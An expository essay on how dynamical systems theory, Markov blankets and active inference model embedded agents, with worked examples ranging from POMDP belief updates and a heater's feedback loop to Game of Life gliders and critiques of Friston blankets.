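# Active inference, dynamical systems and Markov blankets as models of embedded agents

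## What is an embedded agent, and what must a model of one explain?

An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on. People, bacteria and robots are all examples. Each is made of the same kind of matter as its surroundings and occupies a small part of them, and the surroundings can damage or rebuild it. Most mathematical theories of rational action instead describe a decision-maker that stands outside a world, receives observations from it and sends actions back. This simplification is harmless for many purposes, but it becomes a problem when we start from a physical description, which contains only quantities that change over time. We then need to say which of those quantities make up an agent and what that agent believes or wants.

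Three bodies of theory bear on how to model an embedded agent. Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change, treats the agent and its environment as one evolving system. Markov blankets, an idea from statistics, offer a boundary between the two. Active inference, which comes from theoretical neuroscience, describes whatever lies inside the boundary as holding beliefs and acting on them. The usual picture of an agent assumes much of what these theories have to explain.

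### The agent outside its world

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot finding its way around an office building with unreliable wheels and sensors. It models the robot's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP lists the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent and the signals it may receive. It also gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the probability of each signal, and a reward for each action in each state. The agent never sees the state itself, so it keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and uses this to choose its actions.

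Bayes' theorem says how the belief state should change when a signal arrives. For a hypothesis h and evidence e,

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e),

where P(h | e) is the probability of h given e. The new probability of a hypothesis is the old one, scaled up or down by how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence. Kaelbling and colleagues work through a corridor of four cells in a row, with a goal in the third. The other three cells look identical, and the agent starts out equally unsure among them. A move east succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise carries the agent west; at a wall it stays put. After one move east, and before the agent looks, the four cells have probabilities of about 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. The agent looks and sees no goal. The third cell drops to zero, the rest scale up to sum to one, and the belief state becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east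 with no goal in sight, the last cell holds 0.74 of the probability.

Unlike this robot, the agent in Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000) starts without a correct map. In this design, now known as AIXI, the agent and environment are two idealised computers that share one tape for actions and another for perceptions, and keep everything else on private tapes. The agent starts with every program that might be running the environment and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so simpler worlds count for more. It drops the programs that contradict its history, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will keep choosing in the same way. No computer can run AIXI, but no other agent earns more reward on average across computable environments weighted this way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) therefore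 describes it as the upper bound of the Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure of intelligence.

The office robot and AIXI each interact with the world through a fixed channel. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) defines a system as "anything that has an input and an output stream", which makes the channel part of the definition.

### The agent inside its world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call agents of this kind dualistic and illustrate them with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei interacts with the game only through the screen and controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in the game can act directly on his brain. Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her world, she can think about and modify herself,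 and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything else.

Choosing is the first difficulty for an embedded agent. Alexei can compare what the game would do for each button he might press, but Emmy's action is a fact about her world, and she may be able to work it out in advance. Suppose she can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and knows she will take the ten. Taking the five then has probability zero, so computing its expected value by ordinary conditioning requires dividing zero by zero. Demski and Garrabrant also describe a program that searches for proofs about the results of its own choice. Given enough time to search, it always takes the five, because it finds a proof that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing. In formal logic, this if-then statement is true, but only because the program never takes the ten.

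A separate difficulty is that the agent is smaller than its world. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the agent as an automaton running inside its environment and shows that the number of its internal states limits its capacity. Emmy therefore cannot store even one fully detailed hypothesis about her world. Yet the strongest guarantees for Bayesian reasoning assume that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses (realizability). Demski and Garrabrant point out that without this assumption, a Bayesian agent's predictions still end up not much worse than those of its best hypothesis. But its probabilities may oscillate forever, and it may misidentify what causes what.

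More computing power does not remove the problem, as AIXI shows. Its hypotheses are all the programs in a certain class, which does not include AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the first one's hypotheses do not include the true environment.

The world can also alter an agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, so the model cannot represent the effect of a blow to the head. The most obvious repair, which they examine, is to have the agent predict its own actions and perceptions together, as if the same laws produced both. Even in a world that merely echoes each action back, for some sequences of actions the probability this predictor gives to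 the whole run of correct echoes falls to zero. However, an adversary picks those actions, and the agent might never produce them itself. A standard rescaling of the probabilities also restores learning whenever the environment is deterministic. It is not yet known whether the repair works for an agent that chooses its own actions.

Demski and Garrabrant sort the difficulties into four problems:

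- Decision theory asks how an agent can pick the best action when its choice is itself a fact about the world.
- Embedded world-models are models of a world that is too large to fit inside the agent and that contains the agent.
- Robust delegation is the problem of building, or becoming, a more capable successor that stays true to the original goals.
- Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's own parts from working towards goals that conflict with those of the whole.

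They offer this as an informal survey and stress that the four overlap. The *Embedded Agency* topic page on LessWrong, where they first posted the material in 2018, also says that it is not a fully formalised research agenda.

### What a physical model has to supply

All four problems assume that there is an agent, but physics alone does not identify one. In a POMDP, the modeller specifies the agent. The channel separates the agent from the world, the belief state is defined as a probability distribution, and the reward function defines the agent's goal. Someone who opens up a real robot finds circuits and voltages, none of them labelled as a belief or a reward.

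A physical model of an embedded agent therefore has to explain where the agent is, what its states represent about the world, and why its behaviour counts as pursuing a goal. The four problems depend on these explanations. We can't evaluate a choice without separating the agent from the consequences of its choice, or call its world-model too small unless some of its states represent the world. We also can't ask whether a successor or a part shares the agent's goals until we know what it takes for a physical thing to have goals.

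In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask when a system's physical dynamics are consistent with interpreting it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. They assume a machine with given inputs and outputs, which leaves aside the question of where the agent is located. They acknowledge that a general answer may first require extracting such a machine from "a causally closed universe". The need for this step is the biggest difference between an embedded agent and Alexei.

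### States, noise and independence

The candidate answers rely on a few pieces of mathematics that small examples can illustrate. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) defines a dynamical system as a set of times, a set of possible states, and a rule that maps the state at one time to the state at another. The rule may be deterministic or include chance, which modellers call noise.

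Suppose a gate in a cell membrane is either open or closed, and that in any second an open gate closes with probability 0.2 and a closed gate opens with probability 0.1. Of 900 gates that all start open, about 720 are still open after one second and 594 are open after two. The number keeps falling towards 300 and stays near there, because with 300 open and 600 closed, about 60 gates close and about 60 open each second. This is called a steady state because the probabilities (one third open, two thirds closed) no longer change, although individual gates keep opening and closing. Over a long enough period, a single gate would also be open a third of the time. In *Life as we know it*, the neuroscientist Friston (2013) treats probability in this second way, as the share of time a system spends in a state. Systems whose long-run averages settle like this are called ergodic.

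Two quantities are independent if learning one tells an observer nothing about the other. They are conditionally independent, given a third, if this holds once the observer knows the third. Imagine a coin toss, a sensor that reports the result correctly nine times in ten, and a lamp that displays the sensor's report correctly nine times in ten. Lamp and coin agree 82 per cent of the time, so the lamp carries news about the coin. But for an observer who already knows that the sensor reported heads, the lamp shows heads with probability 0.9 however the coin landed. In symbols,

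P(coin, lamp | report) = P(coin | report) × P(lamp | report).

The report screens the lamp off from the coin.

Knowing the state of what lies between two things can make them statistically dependent, even if they were independent before. For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and a bell rings if at least one lands heads. The coins are independent, but once we know the bell has rung, three equally likely results remain (heads-heads, heads-tails and tails-heads), so the second coin shows heads with probability 2/3. That probability rises to 1 if the first coin is tails and falls to 1/2 if it is heads, so each coin is now evidence about the other. Statisticians call a common effect like the bell a collider, and living boundaries contain many of them. Blood flow inside the body and air outside it both affect skin temperature, so knowing that temperature can link the inside to the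 outside as well as separate them.

### What the three frameworks offer

Dynamical systems theory describes agent and environment in the same mathematical language. Ashby and Walter were already working this way in early cybernetics, and *The situated HKB model* dates the larger shift to the 1990s, with Brooks in robotics, Beer in the study of adaptive behaviour and Kelso in the study of coordination. *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction* (Beer, 1995) treats the agent and its environment as two coupled systems that are jointly responsible for what the agent does. The agent is well adapted if their joint path through the space of states satisfies some constraint, such as the animal's energy reserves never running out. This gives a modest account of purpose. The approach is deflationary about beliefs, since Beer cares less about what a state represents than about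 how it shapes later responses. The modeller still decides where to draw the boundary between agent and environment. Calling something a dynamical system also excludes very little, since even the idealised computers in Hutter's model qualify, and Beer concedes in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science* that the bare mathematical idea is too weak to be a scientific theory of anything.

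Markov blankets are a way to define where an agent ends and its environment begins. Judea Pearl introduced the term for probabilistic networks, and Friston applied it to physical systems. A blanket is a set of variables whose values, once known, make the inside and the outside of a system statistically independent. *The Markov blankets of life* accordingly describes the boundary of a living system "in a statistical sense". Friston divides a system's variables into external states, internal states, sensory states that carry influence inward and active states that carry influence outward. On this account, the surface of a cell may be a blanket, but a candle flame has none, because the flow of gas destroys any pattern of interactions almost as soon as it forms.

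Active inference, which Friston and his collaborators developed, addresses belief and purpose. It gives the agent a generative model, a set of probabilities linking hidden causes, actions and observations. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) distinguishes this model from the real process that produces the observations. The agent reduces variational free energy, an upper limit on how improbable its observations are under the model. It can do so by revising its beliefs, adjusting the model, or acting to change what it observes. An engineer can build a machine that works this way without claiming anything about cells. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) separates active inference from the free energy principle, the much broader claim that a system with a suitable boundary and steady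 state can be described as if its inside infers its outside.

The broader claim would turn the three frameworks into a single theory of embedded agents. Friston argues that where forces act only over short distances, remote parts of a system do not influence each other directly, and that this produces a Markov blanket. Given a blanket and ergodic dynamics, the internal states will "appear" to infer what lies outside, and the active states will appear to preserve the system. Friston calls the proof heuristic. If it holds, a modeler doesn't have to specify the agent by hand, because its boundary, its beliefs and at least the appearance of purpose follow from the physics.

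## How does dynamical systems theory describe an agent and its surroundings?

In dynamical systems theory, an agent and its surroundings are two groups of variables in one set of equations. Let x be the state of the agent and y the state of its environment. In the scheme that Beer set out in 1995,

dx/dt = A(x, S(y))

dy/dt = E(y, M(x)),

where dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. A and E are the laws by which the agent and the environment change. S picks out whatever in the environment affects the agent, such as the light that reaches an eye, and M picks out whatever in the agent affects the environment, such as the push of a leg.

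Each system sets the other's parameters. A parameter is a quantity in a system's law of motion that the system does not itself determine, such as the wind for a sailing boat. Changing a parameter affects how the system's state will change, but not its current state. Beer later concluded from this that a sensory input cannot, in general, put an agent into a state that corresponds only to that input, because the effect also depends on the agent's current state.

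The agent's equation contains y, so only the two equations together determine the agent's future. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes the same closed loop in discrete time steps. The agent's state determines an action, the environment changes in response and returns a sensory signal, and the signal changes the agent's state. Together these steps form a single function from one joint state to the next.

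Joint systems like this often settle into an attractor, a set of states that a system approaches from every nearby starting point and then stays in. An attractor may be a single resting state or a repeating cycle, like a steady walking gait. Its basin is the set of all starting states that lead to it. A perturbation is a disturbance from outside the equations, such as a shove, and the system returns to the attractor if the shove leaves it in the same basin. Noise acts like a constant stream of small shoves, so a noisy system hovers around an attractor instead of settling on it.

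### A heater that tracks the weather

Suppose a heater with output h warms a room at temperature T, and the outdoor temperature is T_out. Temperatures are in degrees Celsius and time is in hours.

dT/dt = −(T − T_out) + h

dh/dt = k(20 − T), with k above 0.

The first equation describes the room, which loses heat in proportion to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature and gains heat from the heater. The second describes the heater, whose output rises while the room is below 20 degrees and falls while it is above 20, and k sets how fast.

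The system is at rest when neither the heater's output h nor the room's temperature T is changing. The output is constant only if T = 20, and the temperature is then constant only if h = 20 − T_out. So at rest, h is 15 when it is 5 degrees outside and 20 when it is 0 degrees outside.

To show that the system actually gets there, let u = T − 20 and v = h − (20 − T_out), which measure how far the room and the heater are from rest. The equations become du/dt = −u + v and dv/dt = −ku. Now consider the quantity ku² + v², which is zero only at rest. Its rate of change is

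2ku(−u + v) + 2v(−ku) = −2ku².

This is never positive, so the quantity never grows, and it shrinks whenever the room is not at 20 degrees. If the room passes through 20 while the heater's output is still wrong, that output pushes the temperature away from 20 and the quantity starts shrinking again. The system therefore reaches the resting state from any starting point, at least if the heater is ideal, with no maximum output and the ability to cool as well.

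With k = 0.5, a room has settled at 20 degrees while it is 5 degrees outside. The outdoor temperature suddenly falls to 0. The output is still 15, so the room cools, reaching a low of 16.8 degrees after about an hour and a half. By then the output has risen enough for the room to start warming. After ten hours the room is within a tenth of a degree of 20, and the output is very close to 20.

The heater's state, h, has come to track the outdoor temperature, although the heater measures only the room's temperature. In effect, h is a running total of how far, and for how long, the room has been too cold or too warm. It keeps changing until it exactly offsets the room's heat loss, which depends on the outdoor temperature.

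### Surviving the journey

Beer's notion of a well-adapted agent, whose joint path with its environment satisfies some constraint, goes back to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. Ashby described an organism's physiology in terms of essential variables, such as body temperature, that must stay within limits. These limits enclose a region in the space of possible states, and the organism dies if it crosses the region's edge, called the viability boundary.

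A system can die on its way to a healthy attractor, so its survival can't be judged only by where it ends up. *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology* (McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer, 2025) criticises models of cell death for judging it that way, because a cell can cross the boundary of the viable region before it reaches the attractor. In the heater example, suppose the room contains a tropical plant that dies below 17 degrees. The attractor is at 20, well inside the viable region, but when the outdoor temperature drops from 5 to 0, the room dips to 16.8 and the plant dies. With a faster heater (k = 2), the attractor is the same but the room only dips to 17.8, so the plant lives.

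McShaffrey and colleagues also explain how to separate safe starting states from fatal ones by finding a point on the boundary where the system is moving neither in nor out, then running the equations backwards from it. In the slower-heater example, with 0 degrees outside, that point is a room temperature of 17 degrees and a heater output of 17. The backward path passes through a room temperature of 20 degrees at an output of about 15.35, and any lower output at that temperature is fatal. The plant can therefore survive a sudden fall of 4.6 degrees outdoors, but not one of 5.

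### An agent with no evident model

The heater's output settles at a value from which we can infer the outdoor temperature, so it serves as a record of that temperature. Simulated agents have solved tasks without any apparent model of their surroundings, although Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970 is often taken to mean that every successful agent has one.

Beer analysed one such agent, which slides left and right while objects fall towards it. Its task is to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It senses objects through seven rays, each of which detects only the distance to whatever it hits, and it has 14 simulated neurons. An evolutionary algorithm set the strengths of the connections between neurons by varying them and keeping the versions that scored well. Half of the 14 evolutionary runs produced agents with average scores above 90 per cent, and the best agent averaged 97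 per cent over 10,000 objects dropped from random positions.

This agent first centres an object in its view and then scans back and forth across it. It ends up underneath a circle but moves sharply away from a diamond. Its behaviour depends mainly on the object's width. The circles are 30 units wide and the diamonds about 42, and the agent switches from one behaviour to the other at about 33. But Beer found no neurons that detected circles or corners, and no combination of neurons that represented width.

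The agent had no clear moment of decision. When Beer replaced a falling circle with a diamond, whether the agent still tried to catch it depended on the exact time of the swap, and the agent became committed to the catch and then uncommitted several times before the fall ended. Beer also held objects still at different distances. When they were very close, the agent centred the diamond and avoided the circle, the reverse of its normal behaviour. The ability to tell the shapes apart is a property of the neurons, body and falling object together, and stopping the fall is enough to disrupt it.

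Beer explains the behaviour by working out, for each position of the object in the agent's view, what speed the agent would settle at if the object stayed there. This gives one attractor per position. But the object keeps falling and the agent keeps moving, so the attractor keeps shifting and the agent never reaches it. The analysis correctly predicted that briefly cutting a particular connection at a crucial moment would make the agent avoid circles.

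This is good evidence that we can explain purposeful behaviour without assigning a meaning to any neuron. It is weaker evidence that agents in general can do without models, because the object is always in view and the agent never has to act on something absent. Beer accepts that the task may not demand much representation, and also thinks the word "representation" is too flexible for any such example to refute the idea outright.

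### Optimisation without an optimiser

In the examples so far, the goals came from outside the system. Someone set the heater to 20 degrees, and Beer chose to reward catching circles. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) looks for goal-directedness in how the system's state changes over time. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve from a broad basin towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so despite perturbations. The definition doesn't need to separate agent from environment, because the system includes both what does the optimising and what is being optimised.

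One of Flint's examples is a computer finding the square root of two. The program starts with a guess x and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess while the program runs, it continues from the new value and still arrives at the same answer. Most programs would fail or give a wrong result after such interference.

The basin contains only some of the numbers the computer can store, although Flint writes that any of them will do as a starting value. With Flint's step size, positive guesses up to about 15 lead to √2, and the corresponding negative guesses lead to −√2. Beyond about 22 in either direction, each step overshoots by more than the last and the program never settles. Finding where the basin ends takes some work even in this simple case.

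A building crew shut in with its materials and a blueprint also qualifies, since it will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. Moving billiard balls don't qualify, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't either, because it stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, since it keeps water in but doesn't bring back water that has escaped.

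A tree is Flint's main example of an optimising system with no separable agent. It grows towards full size from a seed or even a stump, but it can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. By contrast, a robot moving a vase divides fairly cleanly into the robot and the vase. Flint suggests that the puzzles Demski and Garrabrant collected arise from assuming a separate optimiser at the outset. Flint's approach helps an observer describe Emmy, but it does not tell Emmy how to compare the five-dollar bill with the ten.

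A ball rolling into a bowl also converges on a small target from a wide basin. Flint accepts that this counts as optimisation and treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A ball alone stops at a barrier, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over, so the system with the robot withstands more kinds of disturbance. *Defining optimization* calls simple attractors "boring optimization", since people usually care about optimisation that is surprising or impressive.

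In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) think that returning to an attractor, even robustly, is too permissive a test of agency. Flames and hurricanes can keep a steady form, as living cells do, and a thermostat keeps bringing a room back to the same temperature. Testing only for convergence misses the difference between a thermostat, whose target is chosen by a person, and a cell, whose processes help to maintain the organisation they depend on.

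Another of Flint's measures, retargetability, might help. It is whether a tiny physical change can give the system a new target. Turning a dial could change the 20 in the heater's equation to 18, while moving the bottom of a valley takes much more effort, so this measure distinguishes the heater from the ball. However, it ranks the tree below the vase-moving robot, because changing the shape the tree grows into would mean altering the DNA in all its cells. Retargetability seems to measure how easily an outsider can redirect a system, which is different from how much of an agent it is.

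### A boundary made by processes

In later work, Beer looks for an agent's boundary in the processes that keep the agent going. He studies this in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other cells are off at the next step. A glider is a pattern of five on-cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Like Emmy, it is made of the same parts as its surroundings, and gliders are not part of the rule.

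The approach draws on the biologists Maturana and Varela, who described a living thing as a network of processes that produces its own parts and boundary. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer therefore treats 17 surrounding off-cells as the glider's membrane and counts them as part of it.

In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul explain how such a pattern holds together. They treat each application of the rule to a cell and its neighbours as a process that turns the cell on, turns it off or leaves it unchanged. The result of one process helps trigger others at the next step. Tracing these links gives a network of 352 processes. Of these, 320 belong to a closed network that keeps regenerating itself, and the other 32 concern cells that the glider sheds as it moves.

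They derive the glider's viability boundary from this network by considering every possible arrangement of the 78 cells that make up the glider and its nearby surroundings. Among the arrangements with a glider in the middle, only about one in 790 allows it to survive the next step. Unlike the plant's limit of 17 degrees, this limit follows from the rule of the grid and the organisation of the glider.

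*Bittorio revisited* (Beer, 2019) also shows that the scheme of two coupled systems fits this world. In small enough grids, Beer works out how the glider responds to its environment and how the environment responds to the glider, then combines the two to find every life the glider could live.

The result is an advance on drawing the boundary by hand, but it still depends on what counts as destroying the glider. Beer and colleagues count it as destroyed if anything disrupts its organisation. If they instead counted it as surviving when it re-formed immediately afterwards, the viability boundary would move. They also say it is unclear what would replace the network of processes in a continuous system, such as chemicals spreading through a liquid, so nobody can yet apply the method to a real cell.

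The glider also shows that having a boundary is different from pursuing a target. It maintains a membrane but survives very few disturbances, while the ball in the bowl recovers from many shoves without maintaining a boundary.

### What the equations leave open

Dynamical systems theory easily accommodates embedded agents, because the agent and its world obey the same kind of law and the agent doesn't need a complete model of the world to act in it. A blow to the head, which AIXI's model cannot represent, is a perturbation of x like any other. But the theory can describe all this without identifying an agent.

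In the heater example, we called the heater the agent and the room its environment. We could equally call the heater and room together the agent, which keeps its internal temperature steady in changing weather, much as a mammal does. The equations are the same either way. We could also replace T and h with their sum and their difference. This would describe the same motion, but neither variable would describe the heater alone or the room alone. The same choice arises when Virgo and colleagues define regulation as keeping the joint state within a good set. Their definition treats agent and environment alike, apart from a technical choice about how to model each, and they say that the observer decides which to regard as the regulator.

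The equations do not determine what the agent's states mean either. At the original rate of heat loss, an output of 20 indicates that it is 0 degrees outside. If the room lost heat twice as fast, the heater would settle at h = 2(20 − T_out), and the same output would indicate 10 degrees. So someone can infer the outside temperature from h only if they already know how fast the room loses heat.

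## What is a Markov blanket, and in what sense is it a boundary?

The equations for the heater and the room left it open whether the room belongs to the agent or to its environment. Markov blankets might settle such questions, because they depend on which variables carry information about which others. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988, in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, as a tool for reasoning about many uncertain quantities at once. A Markov blanket of a variable x is a set B of other variables such that, once we know the values in B, nothing else in the model helps us predict x:

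P(x | B, everything else) = P(x | B).

Pearl worked with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each variable is a node and arrows run from each variable to those that directly depend on it. The arrows never form a loop. We can read a node's blanket from the diagram. It consists of the node's parents (the nodes with arrows into it), its children (the nodes its arrows lead to) and its children's other parents, or co-parents.

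### Toast, smoke and an alarm

Suppose a distracted cook may burn the toast, burnt toast may produce smoke, and smoke sets off an alarm. Pressing a test button also sets off the alarm. The network has five nodes:

distraction → burnt toast → smoke → alarm ← test button

The parent of smoke is burnt toast, its child is the alarm, and its co-parent is the test button. These three form its blanket, and distraction lies outside. To see why, write each variable as its first letter. The probability of any complete situation is the product of the probabilities of each node given its parents:

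P(d) × P(b | d) × P(s | b) × P(t) × P(a | s, t).

Smoke appears only in P(s | b) and P(a | s, t). So if we know every other variable, the probability of smoke depends only on the toast, the alarm and the button.

The button belongs in the blanket, even though pressing it doesn't produce smoke, because knowing whether someone pressed it affects what we can infer about smoke from the alarm. Suppose burnt toast produces smoke half the time, someone presses the button one time in ten, and the alarm sounds only when there is smoke or someone presses the button. If we know the toast has burnt and we hear the alarm, the probability of smoke is 0.5 / 0.55, or about 0.91. If we then learn that someone pressed the button, it falls back to 0.5, because the alarm would have sounded with or without smoke. The alarm is a collider, like the bell in the two-coin example. Learning that the cook was distracted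 doesn't change the probability of smoke, since we already know that the toast burnt.

Markov blankets reduce the computation needed in large networks. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2021) gives a 20-variable example in which a program estimating one hidden variable needs to average over six others instead of 17.

However, every node has a blanket. The blanket of distraction is burnt toast, and the blanket of the button is the alarm and the smoke. These nodes aren't agents, and their blankets aren't physical boundaries.

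### From diagrams to cells

Friston's division of a physical system into external states e, sensory states s, active states a and internal states i restricts which states directly influence which. Leaving out noise, the equations of motion are

de/dt = f_e(e, s, a)

ds/dt = f_s(e, s, a)

da/dt = f_a(s, a, i)

di/dt = f_i(s, a, i).

The internal states do not appear in the first two equations, and the external states do not appear in the last two, so they influence each other only through the sensory and active states.

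To show such a boundary forming, Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 particles. Each particle had a position and an electrochemical state, and nearby particles influenced each other. A randomly chosen third of them could not influence others electrochemically. After 2,048 simulated seconds, Friston used the particles' interactions over the last 256 seconds to pick the eight most densely interconnected particles as the internal ones and to find their blanket with Pearl's rule. The blanket particles surrounded the internal ones, much as a membrane surrounds a cell. The structure fell apart when Friston stopped any one of the three groups (active, sensory or internal particles) from influencing its neighbours electrochemically.

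We should expect the surrounding layer because, as Bruineberg and colleagues point out, the particles are densely packed and interact only at short range, so the ones that influence a central group will be the ones around it. The collapse is more striking, but it also has a simple explanation. Particles attract each other only when their electrochemical states match, so cutting the influences that keep them matched removes the attraction, whether or not the inside and outside were statistically independent.

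Later work connects blankets more closely to living things. According to *The Markov blankets of life*, a cell whose blanket deteriorates ceases to exist. The blankets of cells lie inside those of organs, which lie inside those of whole organisms, and some blankets extend to parts of the local environment. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* treats a spatial edge such as a membrane as a special kind of statistical boundary, one that arises when physical influence depends on distance.

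But *The Markov blankets of life* also gives examples of blankets in nonliving systems. The walls of a container are a blanket between a gas and the heat bath around it, and a beam is a blanket between two pendulum clocks that hang from it. Even on the paper's view, having a blanket is not enough to make something an autonomous agent. The paper reserves autonomy for systems that select actions by their expected consequences, which pendulums cannot do.

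### Three conditions with one name

"Markov blanket" can refer to three different conditions, and a system may meet one without meeting the others. Let b stand for the sensory and active states together.

A cut in a causal graph is an absence of direct influence between inside and outside. The four equations above describe one. In symbols,

∂f_i/∂e = ∂f_a/∂e = 0 and ∂f_e/∂i = ∂f_s/∂i = 0,

which means that changing the external states alone makes no immediate difference to how the internal and active states are moving, and changing the internal states alone makes none to the external and sensory ones. To check this, an observer must either know the laws of motion or intervene, by disturbing one variable while holding the others fixed. Watching is not enough, since two variables may move together because of a common cause.

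A steady-state blanket is a statement about probabilities at a single moment:

P(e, i | b) = P(e | b) × P(i | b).

An observer can check for a Markov blanket without knowing the system's laws of motion. The observer needs many snapshots of the whole system in its steady state, including the outside, to estimate how often each combination of values occurs. The order of the snapshots doesn't matter.

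A path blanket involves whole histories. If e[0,T] is everything the external states do between time 0 and time T, the condition is

P(e[0,T], i[0,T] | b[0,T]) = P(e[0,T] | b[0,T]) × P(i[0,T] | b[0,T]).

Checking this directly would take many complete recordings with the same boundary history. A boundary that is either on or off, read once a second, has more than a billion billion possible histories in a minute, and a real cell goes through only one of them. In practice the observer has to calculate the probabilities from a trusted model of how the system changes.

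A path blanket can exist without a steady-state blanket. For example, a coin lies untouched on a table. Every second a sensor reports which side is up, correctly nine times in ten, and a memory stores the previous report. The coin influences the memory only through the sensor. If the current report is heads, the coin is heads with probability 0.9. If the memory also holds heads, the probability rises to about 0.99, and if the memory holds tails, it falls to 0.5. So the sensor's present state does not screen the memory off from the coin. But given every report the sensor has made, the memory adds no information about the coin, because it only repeats one of those reports.

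Conversely, one variable can directly influence another even though the two are statistically independent at any one moment. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin every second, and a memory directly copies the previous toss, with no sensor in between. The memory carries no information about the current toss, so an observer with only snapshots would find the two independent. An observer with recordings would see that the memory repeats every toss a second late.

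Researchers dispute when a cut in the equations of motion also produces a blanket of either statistical kind.

Pearl's rule also requires a network without loops, but agents and environments influence each other in loops. In the soup, Friston applied the rule to a table of influences that contained loops. A modeller can remove the loops by giving each variable a separate node at each moment, so that arrows run only from earlier to later. But in the heater example, this places the outdoor temperature in the heater's blanket, even though the heater never senses it. The room temperature just after noon depends on both the heater's output and the outdoor temperature at noon, which makes the outdoor temperature a co-parent.

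### The map and the territory

Bruineberg and colleagues call the original idea a "Pearl blanket" and the newer one a "Friston blanket". A Pearl blanket is a feature of a model, which they call the map. A statistician can use one to shorten a calculation without supposing that the toast, the alarm and the button form a real boundary around the smoke. A Friston blanket is meant to be part of the territory, a real boundary that a living thing has and can lose.

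They complain that writers on active inference move from one to the other without argument. They quote a paper in which Allen and Friston first write that a boundary "can be described as a Markov blanket", and a page later that a system's existence depends on conserving this boundary. In another paper, Ramstead and colleagues call blankets "a result of the system's dynamics" but later speak of "placing our Markov blanket around Homo sapiens". The second phrase treats the blanket as something we place, and if we can place it wherever we like, we have not discovered it in the system.

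The knee-jerk reflex illustrates the problem. A doctor's hammer makes neurons in the patient's spine fire, and the leg kicks. The patient's brain can also make those neurons fire, and a stranger could move the leg by kicking it. As a network:

doctor's intention → hammer → spinal neurons ← motor command ← patient's intention

spinal neurons → leg movement ← stranger's kick

Suppose we treat the motor command from the patient's brain as the internal state. Its child is the spinal neurons, which the hammer also influences, so the hammer is a co-parent and therefore part of the patient's blanket. Friston classes a blanket state as sensory if external states influence it. The doctor's intention moves the hammer, so the hammer would even be one of the patient's sensory states.

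If we treat the spinal neurons as internal instead, the leg movement becomes their child, and the stranger's kick enters the blanket as the movement's other parent. The patient's motor command becomes a sensory state. Wherever we draw the line, something outside the body could also cause the child, and the rule will place it in the blanket.

A more detailed model would change the answer again. The hammer hits a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine. What counts as the direct cause of the neurons' firing depends on how many of these steps the modeller includes.

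The soup depends on similar choices, such as Friston's decision to have eight internal particles. Bruineberg and colleagues also object that the analysis counts only electrochemical influences and ignores mechanical forces. Friston writes that the two follow the same pattern of connections, but particles that lose their electrochemical influence in the simulation still interact mechanically with their neighbours.

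Getting from a Pearl blanket to a Friston blanket therefore takes more than the definition of conditional independence. It takes assumptions about which variables to include, which influences count and which states are internal, and an argument that the "sensory" and "active" states really involve sensing and acting.

Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that two research programmes have become confused with each other. In "inference with a model", a scientist (or a brain) uses a model to work out hidden causes, and any blankets are features of the model. They regard this programme as productive neuroscience. In "inference within a model", researchers ask when one part of a system comes to infer the states of another. They think this second programme can show where agents end only if its supporters add premises about how the mathematics relates to the world. They also suggest a more modest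 version, in which researchers study how boundaries form in idealised worlds, as Beer does with the glider.

This argument is convincing against inferring an agent's boundary from a graph alone, but it is weaker against someone who states the extra assumptions and defends them.

### Can a boundary depend on choices and still be real?

The paper drew 35 published commentaries. According to one reply, a system does have many blankets, but this is not a fault. A person is an agent, but arguably so are their white blood cells and the company they work for. A theory with only one boundary here would leave out some of these agents.

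Markov blankets are far more common than agents. For example, half a cell has one. Friston recognised this problem in 2013 and conjectured that living things have blankets with unusually low entropy, meaning that their states vary little over time. But he added that a petrified stone also has low entropy, whereas living things move around and act. A theory of agents may allow many boundaries, but it needs a way to rule most of them out.

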